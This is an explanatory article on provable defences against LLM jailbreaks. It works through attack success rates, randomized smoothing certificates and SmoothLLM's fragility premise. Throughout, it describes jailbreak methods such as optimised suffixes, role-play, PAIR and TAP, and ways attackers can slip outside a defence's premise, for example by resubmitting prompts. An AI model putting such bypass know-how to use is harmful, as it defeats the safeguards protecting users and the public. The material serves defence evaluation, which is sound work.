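# Conditional guarantees in AI safety defences: what happens when the premise fails

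## What a conditional guarantee says and what it leaves open

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it as an attack that transforms a harmful prompt the model would normally refuse into another prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge (a person or, more often, a program) finds that the model's answer fulfils the intent of the original prompt. The judge never sees the transformed prompt, because its wording may obscure that intent.

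Some defences against jailbreaks retrain the model. Others, called wrappers, modify or screen the model's inputs or outputs without changing its parameters, so even someone who can only send queries to a model can add one. Many wrappers contain a safety filter, a classifier that labels a text harmful or not harmful. The model with no defence around it is called the raw model.

A token-level attack adds machine-optimised strings to a harmful request. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such attacks as a direct search over *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads, often for a suffix that suppresses refusal. A semantic attack works through what the prompt means, for instance by placing the request inside a role-play. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a prompt semantic when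 it reads as fluent language, about as probable under a reference model as ordinary text, and contains no compact piece whose removal would neutralise it. The difference between the two kinds of attack matters for proofs because a theorem can refer to the length of a suffix, but nobody has a comparable measure for the meaning of a role-play.

### Measured success rates and proofs

Attacks and defences are both usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. The ASR depends on who judges the answers and how often the attacker may try. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests each. Attacks that translate the request into a little-used language had an ASR of 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7%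 when a second language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the "successful" answers from one of the models had only translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts has an equally large effect. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 the plain requests, without any attack. The ASR was 0% under every judge with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it rose to 50% under the stricter language-model judge and 100% under phrase matching.

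An ASR is an empirical result that covers only the attacks that were run. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, notes that a violation found in testing shows that the system is insecure in that respect, while a test without violations certifies nothing beyond what was tested. Defences built on such results tend to answer the attacks known at the time. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critical paper on provable defences, describes the resulting cycle, in which each new defence meets a new attack that it was not built for.

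A proof can break this cycle within limits. A certificate covers every attack in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has tried yet. Descriptions of a guarantee can easily omit these limits. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), for instance, presents a wrapper that works with any model, including closed ones, and its title mentions no condition on the guarantee. Cullen and colleagues worry that an operator who hears "guaranteed" may see no need for other security measures, although the assurance is tied to a particular threat model, size of change and data.

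### The guarantee as an implication

A conditional guarantee has the form of an if-then statement:

*If the premise holds, then the probability of failure is at most d.*

The premise might be that the attack is a suffix of at most 20 tokens. In the older literature on image classifiers, which Cullen and colleagues review, the premise is that an altered input lies within distance ε of the original. If it does, the classifier gives both the same label.

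An implication of this kind rules out only the case where the premise is true and the failure probability is above d. If the premise is false, the theorem remains correct whether failure is rare or certain. One common mistake is to assume that the bound d still holds when the premise is false. Another is to treat the false premise as evidence that the defence will fail.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, turn a general-purpose language model into a safety filter by giving it written instructions for when to block a text. They search for instructions that let harmless traffic through while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen level α. The proof of this bound assumes that future attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled attacks used for calibration. That premise fails when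 an attacker sends many variants of one attack until a variant passes, and Jawad and colleagues say that their certificate does not cover this case.

They tested it anyway, with 30 attacks and up to 100 variants of each. A filter certified at α = 0.10 had a missed-attack rate of at most 0.07, or two attacks out of 30. Filters whose instructions came from ordinary optimisation, with no risk limit or certificate, reached 0.8 on the same test, which shows that the test was hard. The theorem does not explain the certified filter's low rate, because its premise was false. A likelier explanation is that the filter was strict, since with the same model and the same α, the certified instructions blocked 42% of harmless texts in the main experiment. The test also covered only 30 attacks with one set of variants, so a different attack could do better.

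The conclusion of a conditional guarantee needs as much attention as its premise. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate that a label stays constant does not show that the label is correct. In their example, a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence receives a certificate for every input but is useless. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether the guarantee covers harmful answers themselves or only a proxy, such as a filter's label.

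### Three situations that look alike from outside

Suppose a defence with a proven bound lets a harmful answer through. There are three quite different explanations, and people often run them together.

**The premise was false.** The attack may have been a role-play when the theorem covered only suffixes, or the mix of attacks may have shifted since calibration. Neither better luck nor a larger sample would have made the theorem apply.

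**The premise was true, but a parameter was out of range.** A bound depends on quantities such as the number of votes a wrapper takes or the number of labelled examples used to test a filter. If these are too small, the bound can be vacuous, allowing failure with probability 1. In the method of Jawad and colleagues, with a single candidate instruction, a permitted error of 0.10 and no missed attacks among m labelled attacks, the upper bound on the missed-attack rate is 1 − 0.10^(1/m). This first falls below 0.10 at m = 22, so a filter that missed none of 21 attacks would still not be certified. When the procedure compares 20 candidates at once, each has to pass at the stricter level of 0.005, and the minimum rises to 51. Their simpler procedure, which certifies from a fixed pool of candidates, returned no filter in four of twelve settings because it could not certify any candidate. Possible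 causes include small samples and a pool without a good enough candidate.

**The premise was true, the bound was meaningful, and the unlucky event occurred.** A bound of d = 0.01 permits one failure in a hundred. Jawad and colleagues make two such allowances. The level α is the share of attacks that a certified filter may miss, so a filter certified at 0.20 that misses one attack in five still meets its guarantee. The error δ = 0.10 is the chance that the calibration sample was unrepresentative and the filter's true miss rate exceeds α. They redrew the data 50 times at each of two levels, which produced 49 certified filters and one abstention at α = 0.20, and 50 certified filters at α = 0.30. None of the 99 filters exceeded its level on held-out attacks. With δ = 0.10, the bound would have allowed about five to do so in each set of 50, so it was conservative on these data.

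Whether a premise is false or a parameter is out of range depends partly on wording. Suppose a theorem covers suffixes of at most 20 tokens and an attacker uses one of 25. If the premise includes the limit, the premise is false. It is equally reasonable to say that the attack is of the right kind but the limit is too low, in which case the remedy is to raise the limit, which takes more computation. A role-play attack is not a suffix of any length, so the premise is false under either wording.

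A per-query bound gives weak protection against an attacker who can query repeatedly, because the chance of at least one failure grows with each query. If a wrapper draws fresh randomness for each query and fails with probability 0.01 each time, the formula for repeated attempts also applies to it. An attacker with 90 independent tries then succeeds at least once with probability of about 0.6, even though the bound holds for every try.

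### How much the outside cases count

Real traffic contains attacks inside the premise and attacks outside it. Let c be the share of attacks inside, d the proven bound for them, and r the failure rate for the rest. Splitting the attacks into these two groups gives

overall failure ≤ c × d + (1 − c) × r.

This is the ordinary rule for averaging over two cases. Alpay and Alpay prove an identity of the same form for agents. Their two groups are inputs from which the defence has removed the forbidden text and inputs in which that text is still visible to the model.

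With d = 0.01 and r = 0.4 the bound comes out as follows.

| Share of attacks inside the premise (c) | Contribution from inside | Contribution from outside | Bound on overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Even when nine attacks in ten satisfy the premise (c = 0.9), the remaining tenth supplies most of the total. A proof ten times as strong, with d = 0.001, would lower the total from 0.049 to 0.041, while halving r would lower it to 0.029. The theorem doesn't limit r, so somebody has to measure it. Without a measurement, the only safe value is r = 1, which raises the bound to 0.109.

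The share c depends on the traffic, not the defence, so a value of c measured on a test set describes only that test set. An attacker who can choose the attack will choose one outside the premise as long as r is larger than d. This lowers c to 0 and raises the total to 0.4, so the proof contributes nothing to the result. Even 0.4 may be too low, because r is an average over the outside attacks and a determined attacker looks for the most effective one. Cullen and colleagues note that the attacker needs only one working example, while the defender ideally has to stop them all.

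### What the user gets when the premise fails

When a defence's theorem does not apply, its wrapper still alters prompts, takes votes and blocks texts, so r cannot be assumed to equal the raw model's ASR. How the defended system behaves in this case is its fallback behaviour, and there are three kinds.

- The fallback is the *same as* the raw model when the wrapper's interventions make no difference to the rate of harmful answers.
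- It is *better than* the raw model when the wrapper stops some attacks for reasons that the proof does not cover, as the strict filter above probably did.
- It is *worse than* the raw model when the intervention itself makes harmful answers more frequent.

The worst of these is possible only for some designs. A filter that either passes a text unchanged or blocks it can remove harmful answers but cannot create them, provided one compares the same sampled answers with and without the filter. But a wrapper that rewrites or scrambles the prompt gives the model a text that its safety training may never have covered, and the model may refuse that text more or less often than the original.

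Part of the fallback is a design decision. In the filter of Jawad and colleagues, a reply that the program cannot read as "block" or "allow" counts as "allow", so the text passes through. Counting such replies as "block" would have been safer but would have stopped some harmless text. *RAILS* (2026), a protocol for checking transactions between commercial AI agents, is more cautious. When the only evidence of a defect is an unsigned note, it returns the verdict "unverifiable" and does not settle. This works because a program can check whether a document is signed. A jailbreak filter has no similar check for whether a prompt came from the calibration distribution, so it cannot switch to a cautious default when the prompt came from elsewhere.

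Pratap and colleagues, in their audit of six defences, write that outside the premise "the certificate is silent, and the defense inherits whatever the raw model does". The first clause follows from logic, but the second is an empirical claim, and their own measurements include attack success rates equal to, below and above those of the undefended model. The second claim therefore needs checking for each defence against the raw model's attack success rate on the same prompts, with the same judge and number of attempts.

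## Smoothing certificates whose premise is a distance

Several provable defences for language models adapt randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed for image classifiers. Its certificate covers every attack that moves the input by less than a computed distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any existing classifier, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier around it:

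1. Copy the image many times and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of every copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy and count the labels. The most frequent label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound pA on the probability of the top label and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other label.
4. Compute the radius r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

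Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the probability below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every altered image closer than r. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget could change one value by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each.

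Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem by finding the worst-case base classifier. When an attacker alters the image, all its noisy copies move with it. The damage is greatest if all the copies with a different label lie in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary. With two labels, the share of votes for the original label after a move of length s is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. In the example, the share falls from 90% to 78% at s = 0.25, 61% at s = 0.5 and 50% at s = 0.64.

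The theorem holds for every base classifier, including networks too large to analyse, because this calculation assumes the worst one. The premise therefore concerns only how far the attacker moves the input. The base classifier still determines the radius. If noise makes its predictions inconsistent, pA stays close to one half and the radius close to zero, which is why Cohen and colleagues train their base classifiers on noisy images.

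On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly labelled and certified 49% of test images. This fell to 37%, 19% and 12% for radii of 1, 2 and 3. Larger radii need more noise, and the classifier tuned for radius 3 was right on only 44% of unaltered images, compared with 67% for the one tuned for 0.5. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies of the image and 110 seconds to compute, and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

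Even inside the radius, the theorem applies only to the ideal vote over all possible noise. A working system takes a finite number of votes and abstains when the result is close, so an attacker who stays inside the radius can push the vote towards a tie and make the system abstain often.

### Outside the radius

The theorem does not cover attacks that move the input further than r. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any such move, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes. Enlarging the radius therefore requires more information about the base classifier, but the classifier in use may still withstand the attack.

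How a smoothed classifier behaves beyond its certified radius depends on the base classifier. If the base classifier separates two labels by a flat boundary, some attack just beyond the radius always succeeds. If it gives every image the same label, no attack can succeed at any distance, even though 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 yield a certified radius of only about 1.9.

Distance is also a poor measure of how visible an attack is. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness step moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.52, more than twice the radius in the example, though a viewer would hardly notice. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion between kinds of distance. If an attacker limits the largest change to any one value, a Euclidean radius r guarantees protection only up to a change of r/√d, where d is the number of values. With r = 0.64 and this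 image size, that is less than half a brightness step. They add that a rotated or shifted image is unlikely to satisfy such a premise.

### Certificates for wrong labels

A certificate at an input x gives no information about whether somebody has attacked x, because a certified label can be wrong. This is Theorem 1 of Cullen and colleagues. They assign a confidence of 0.75 to a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. With two labels and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.34 for every input, whether it is a clean photograph, an attacked one or pure noise.

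The same can happen with a classifier that works well. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "dog" and a certified radius of 0.64. An attacker alters it by a distance of 1.5, and the classifier now labels 90% of its noisy copies "cat". The altered photograph also receives a radius of 0.64. Both certificates are valid, and they don't contradict each other because the images are far enough apart that their certified regions don't overlap. But the user sees only the second image and its certificate. Published figures for certified accuracy avoid this problem because the experimenters know the true labels.

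How much this matters depends on what the user knows about the attacker. If no attacker can move an input further than ε, and the received image has a radius above ε, then the original image lies inside that radius and has the same label. The attack has not changed the label, and the only remaining risk is an ordinary classification error. Without a known limit on the attacker, the user cannot draw this conclusion, so Theorem 1 is most damaging where nobody has checked the premise.

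Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate still excludes a whole family of attacks. Cullen and colleagues agree, and they concede that partial protection improves security. They worry that operators will neglect other safeguards, but this is a claim about users and doesn't affect the theorem. They also warn that an attacker who can see the radii learns where not to search, so operators should show certificates only to trusted people.

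### From pixel distances to token counts

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because words are not numerical values. A natural substitute for distance is the number of tokens the attacker changes. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had already certified image classifiers against a limited number of changed pixels by hiding random pixels instead of adding noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their median certificate covered 8 changed pixels, while in tests the classifier withstood a median of up to 31. The gap could mean that the classifier was much more robust than the certificate proved, or that better attacks would have needed fewer pixels.

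*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prompts and calls the method Certified Semantic Smoothing. It divides the input into a fixed part, which contains the operator's instructions and the formatting of the conversation, and a mutable part of N tokens, which the user writes. The premise is that the attacker changes at most R tokens in the mutable part and none in the fixed part. For each vote, the method keeps k random mutable tokens and stops the model from attending to the others. The model responds to each thinned prompt by refusing or complying, and the majority decides. The method also changes the model itself, by fine-tuning it on thinned prompts so that it can judge them.

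The certificate depends on how often a thinned copy contains none of the R changed tokens. That happens with probability

ρ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Such copies are identical before and after the attack, so the model treats them identically. In the worst case the attacker controls all the others. The winning label can then lose a share of 1 − ρ and its rival can gain as much, so the majority is safe if

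pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ).

The proof ends with this condition, but the theorem and the certification algorithm use pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ, which is too weak. For example, if a prompt has ten mutable tokens, each copy keeps seven, and the attacker changes one, then the changed token appears in 70% of the copies and ρ = 0.3. Suppose the model refuses every copy of the original prompt but complies whenever the new token is present. The original margin is 1, above the 0.4 that the algorithm requires, so the prompt receives a certificate. After the change, the model complies in 70% of the copies and the majority flips. Cheng and colleagues use a model of this type to argue that their bound cannot be improved.

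The condition in the proof can hold only if ρ exceeds one half, because the margin cannot exceed 1. The radius therefore has a maximum even when every vote agrees. The table compares that maximum with the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report, and also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Share of mutable tokens kept | Reported median radius (tokens) | Largest radius the proof allows (tokens) | MMLU accuracy |
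|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 0.3 | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

At the recommended setting of 0.7, the proof does not cover even one changed token. But another table in the paper gives an average radius of 14.6 tokens for this setting under one attack. Even the weaker condition gives a radius of at most seven tokens with 100,000 votes, so the reported radii should not count as proven.

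The attack tests do not depend on the theorem. On Llama-3-8B, an open model, the method at the 0.7 setting reduced the success rate of a gradient-based token-level attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. It reduced the success rate of TAP, an attack in which a language model writes the prompts, from 68.9% to 0.8%. Part of this improvement may come from the fine-tuning, which included examples of harmful requests, and the comparison with the undefended model does not separate that effect from the effect of the vote. It is also unclear how much the method reduces usefulness. One table lists accuracy on harmless questions as 94.1%, while the MMLU figure for the same setting is 67.9%, although the paper describes both as the MMLU measure of usefulness.

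### Rewording and the token count

A reworded request can keep its meaning while almost every token changes. If all N mutable tokens differ from the original, every thinned copy contains a changed token, so ρ is 0 and no certificate for the plain request covers the reworded one. Rewriting a request as a role-play also adds text. Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their description of the attacker, but their distance measure compares the two prompts position by position. One extra word at the start shifts everything after it and can count as a change at nearly every position.

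The reworded prompt can still receive its own certificate. The algorithm attaches a radius to whichever label wins, so if the model complies with nearly every thinned copy, the certificate is for compliance. This is the language-model version of a certified adversarial example. TAP's low success rate measures how the defence behaves when the distance premise fails, because prompts that a language model writes from scratch will seldom lie within a few token changes of the plain request.

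Changing only a few tokens can also change a prompt's meaning greatly. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give the example of "how to make a bomb", which becomes a harmless request when "cake" replaces the last word. A filter that gives both prompts the same label is wrong about one of them, so the certified radius for this sentence should be zero, however good the filter is.

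### How large provable radii for prompts are

Chen and colleagues use this observation to estimate an upper limit on the certified radius. They count how many words one must change before a harmful request stops being harmful, then subtract one. For AdvBench, a standard set of short harmful requests, the limit averages 2.12 tokens. A safety filter built from GPT-4o, which votes on copies of the request with randomly replaced tokens, had an average certified radius of 2.02, close to the limit. The same method with the open model Vicuna-7B reached 1.02.

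These bounds come from treating the search for the least favourable filter as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked one. The solver chooses items whose weights add up to the filter's measured detection rate and whose total value is as low as possible. That total value is the detection rate guaranteed under attack. If the noise masks each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, the guaranteed rate is at most β^d, since only copies with every changed token masked look the same as before. The guarantee for a majority vote holds only if this rate exceeds one half. With β = 0.3, roughly the recommended setting of Certified Semantic Smoothing, changing a single token lowers the rate to at most 0.3.

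Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by dropping the majority vote. With β = 0.1, their filter blocks a prompt if at least about 5 in 100,000 noisy copies look harmful. This threshold is usable only because they wrote the filter's instructions so that harmless prompts almost never trigger it, and applying the threshold reliably takes a very large number of votes. The threshold also limits the radius under masking to four tokens, because 0.1⁴ is above it and 0.1⁵ is below it. When they repeated each request five times to imitate longer prompts, the estimated human limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the average certified radius under masking was only 3.88.

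Suffixes are easier to certify because the original request stays intact. With β = 0.25 and Llama-3-8B, the average certified suffix length was 6.41 tokens, while common attacks use suffixes of about 20 tokens. More noise makes it possible to certify longer suffixes, and at β = 1 the method deletes the suffix entirely and checks the rest, much as erase-and-check does. Chen and colleagues warn against going that far, since a few added words can legitimately change what a prompt asks for.

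Chen and colleagues' certificates do not cover insertions and deletions in general, or long prompts in natural language. They tested smoothing on such prompts separately, using a wrapper that randomly replaces tokens and repairs the text with a second model before passing it on. Against one token-level attack on Vicuna-7B, smoothing raised the share of 50 harmful requests that the model resisted from 0% to 98%. Against an attack that fills the prompt with worked examples, it lowered the share from 66% to 16%. On the same attack, Llama-3-8B dropped from 86% to 73%, while Llama-2-7B stayed at 100%. They suggest that the repair step may rephrase the prompt in a way that makes the harmful request harder to recognise.

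## SmoothLLM and the premise that attacks are fragile

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) takes its randomly altered copies and its vote from randomized smoothing. It assumes that the attack is fragile, meaning that it stops working once a few of its characters change, whereas randomized smoothing assumes a limit on how far the attacker moves the input. Whether an attack is fragile depends on how the particular model reacts to it, so nobody can check the premise by measuring the prompt.

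The idea came from experiments with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a token-level attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix. The suffixes look like nonsense, and Robey and colleagues noticed that randomly changing some of their characters often made the attack fail.

### How the algorithm works

SmoothLLM has three settings: the number of copies N, the percentage q of characters to change, and a threshold γ, which is normally one half. It handles a prompt as follows:

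1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model and collect the N answers.
3. Have a judge label each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
4. Set the vote to 1 if the share of answers labelled 1 is greater than γ, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer whose label agrees with the vote.

The changes can be swaps (new random characters at scattered positions), patches (new characters in one continuous stretch) or insertions. They can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the wrapper has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it begins. With an even number of copies, a tie counts as 0, which favours the defence.

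In the last step, the wrapper returns a jailbreak when most of the answers are jailbreaks. The judge that Robey and colleagues use for GCG on open models helps explain why. It labels an answer 1 if the answer contains none of 13 phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a helpful answer to a harmless question also gets the label 1. If the wrapper blocked every prompt with a vote of 1, it would block ordinary use. In practice, the vote decides whether the wrapper returns a refusal or an answer that complies.

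### The exact premise

Write the attack prompt as [G; S], where G is the harmful request and S is a suffix of m_S characters, and suppose that this prompt jailbreaks the model. The suffix S is *k-unstable* if the following holds for every suffix S′ of the same length:

*the judge labels the answer to [G; S′] as 0 if and only if S′ differs from S in at least k positions.*

The "if and only if" means that k or more changes always stop the attack and fewer than k never do. A safety guarantee needs only the first claim. If fewer than k changes sometimes stop the attack too, the formula below becomes a lower bound on the defence's success.

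Taken literally, the definition requires the working suffixes of a given length to be exactly the strings within k − 1 changes of S. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of the same length for one request, at most one of them can be k-unstable, because only one can lie at the centre of that set. Robey and colleagues call the premise a simplifying assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra later found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) that attack success declines gradually as the number of changes grows, rather than dropping suddenly to zero.

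The guarantee also requires that k changes to the suffix stop the attack whatever happens to the request G. The definition of k-instability covers only changes to the suffix while G stays intact, but SmoothLLM alters both. The proof treats a copy with a damaged request as if the request were intact.

### From the premise to a probability

The defence success probability (DSP) is the chance that the judge labels the returned answer 0. Let α be the chance that a single randomly changed copy fails to jailbreak the model. The copies are independent, and at γ = ½ the defence succeeds if at least half of them fail to jailbreak. The number of such copies follows a binomial distribution, so

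DSP = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to t = N.

Each term is the probability that exactly t of the N copies fail to jailbreak. The formula applies to any prompt, fragile or not. The fragility premise is used only to calculate α without querying the model.

For swaps, that calculation has two parts. The wrapper picks M = ⌊qm⌋ of the prompt's m positions at random, and the chance that exactly i of them lie in the suffix is

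h(i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

A new character matches the old one with probability 1/v, where v is the size of the alphabet, so some picked positions stay the same. Let b(i) be the probability that at least k of the i picked suffix positions really change. A k-unstable attack fails exactly when that happens, which gives

α = Σ h(i) b(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

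In the formula for h(i), Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i), and Pratap and colleagues repeat the misprint. The term should count the ways to choose i positions from the m_S in the suffix, as it does in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's version. With the misprint, the probabilities in the example below would add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1, and the defence would almost never succeed for any k. Robey and colleagues describe high success probabilities in their plots, so they presumably calculated them with a correct formula.

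The example uses their average lengths for attacks on Llama 2, which are m = 168 characters for the prompt and m_S = 95 for the suffix. The alphabet has v = 100 characters, and the wrapper makes N = 10 copies. It picks 16 positions per copy at q = 10% and 8 at q = 5%.

| Changes needed to stop the attack (k) | α at q = 10% | DSP at q = 10% | DSP at q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99998 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
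| 5 | 0.991 | almost 1 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.00000001 |
| 9 | 0.598 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.087 | 0.0009 | 0 |

At q = 10%, the guarantee fails between k = 8 and k = 12, well before k reaches 16, because on average only about nine of the 16 picked positions fall in the suffix and the other seven fall in the request. An attack that takes eight suffix changes to break fails 99% of the time, but one that takes twelve almost always succeeds. The 99% applies to a single submission, and SmoothLLM draws new random changes each time, so an attacker can resubmit the prompt.

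Raising q strengthens the guarantee but also damages harmless prompts. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, swaps at q = 5% with ten copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 62.1% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 66.1%. Patches with 20 copies lowered accuracy less, to 70.3% and 71.9%. Robey and colleagues consider the loss manageable up to q = 5%, but at that setting the guarantee already fails for an attack with k = 8.

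The defender also does not know k or m_S for an incoming prompt. SmoothLLM's votes do not provide an equivalent of the certified radius, so the DSP describes a hypothetical attack with assumed properties.

### What the vote amplifies

A majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps the defence only if most copies fail to jailbreak the model and otherwise helps the attacker.

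| Chance that one copy fails to jailbreak (α) | DSP with 10 copies | DSP with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | almost 1 |

With α = 0.3, a single perturbed copy stops the attack 30% of the time, but a vote of ten copies stops it only 15% of the time. A vote of twenty lowers this to 5%. A vote of ten matches a single copy at about α = 0.42, which is below one half because ties count as wins for the defence.

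SmoothLLM can perform worse than the raw model even when its random character changes have no effect. Suppose a model samples its answers at random and refuses a certain role-play prompt 30% of the time, with or without the changes. Without a defence, the attack succeeds 70% of the time. With SmoothLLM and ten copies, it succeeds 85% of the time, because SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority of copies, and the majority usually complies.

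The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using it with an α averaged over a test set can mislead. If half the prompts always jailbreak the model and half never do, the average α is 0.5, for which the formula gives a DSP of 0.62. But voting changes nothing for either half, so the defence succeeds on 50% of the prompts.

### Too many changes needed, or no threshold at all

Breaking an attack can take more character changes than the wrapper makes. If k = 17 and the wrapper changes 16 characters, no copy reaches the threshold. The definition then implies that every copy jailbreaks the model, so α and the DSP are both zero and the defence is predicted to fail every time. Robey and colleagues limit their formal statement to values of k up to the smaller of M and m_S, but this case follows from their definition. The operator can respond by raising q.

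That prediction assumes that fewer than k changes never stop the attack. Without that assumption, zero is only a trivial lower bound on the DSP.

For other attacks no suitable k exists, because the number of changed characters does not determine whether the attack fails. In a role-play prompt, changing a few letters in the central word may make the request unintelligible, while twenty spelling errors elsewhere leave the meaning clear. The formula for α does not apply to such a prompt, even with a higher q. The prompt still has a true value of α, which anyone with access to the model could estimate by sending perturbed copies and counting the refusals. The binomial formula would turn that estimate into a DSP.

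Pratap and colleagues combine the two cases when they describe a semantic attack as a suffix that fills almost the whole prompt and has k greater than M. Under this description, the formula predicts that SmoothLLM will fail against every semantic attack. If there is no threshold, the formula makes no prediction.

### The original experiments

Robey and colleagues first tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, two open models from 2023. Without a defence, GCG had an ASR of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%.

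These results are better evidence that the wrapper is useful than that the strict premise is true. The paper claims that changing 10% of a suffix brings the ASR below 1%. But SmoothLLM with two copies and swaps at q = 10% still had an ASR of 13.9% on Vicuna. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both jailbreak the model, so the average success rate of a single copy must have been at least 13.9% and could have been as high as 37%. According to an appendix, the data behind the 1% claim came from SmoothLLM runs with two to ten copies, so the figure probably includes the effect of the vote. Some of the 13.9% may be false positives, because the judge can misclassify a confused answer as a jailbreak.

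A further comparison used JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark that fixes the requests, the attack prompts and the judge. The comparison included PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request until another complies. Robey and colleagues class PAIR as a semantic attack, and the theorem does not cover it because it adds no suffix. The perplexity filter in the table blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The variant in the last row for each attack answers the unperturbed prompt. SmoothLLM and the variant both used ten copies and q = 5%.

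| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | none | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| PAIR | variant | 43% | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| GCG | none | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% or 3% |
| GCG | variant | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

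The GPT-4 entry for SmoothLLM against GCG differs between two tables in the paper. Against GCG, the perplexity filter did about as well as SmoothLLM without needing extra answers from the defended model. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, although nearly half of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna still worked.

SmoothLLM lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of PAIR prompts on Vicuna from 82% to 47%, so the fallback behaviour was better than the raw model in this test. The ASR would have stayed at 82% if every prompt had needed more changes than SmoothLLM made. The improvement does not extend to all semantic attacks, since Pratap and colleagues report that character changes increased the ASR in one of their tests.

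Some of the headline results are more favourable than those in this table. Robey and colleagues report a 29-fold reduction in PAIR's success on GPT-3.5, while the table shows about a sixfold reduction. For some of their charts, they tried many combinations of N and q and plotted the best one, which an operator facing an unknown attack could not do. The 2024 revision still described the results as the state of the art, but the journal version of *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) claims only "improved robustness".

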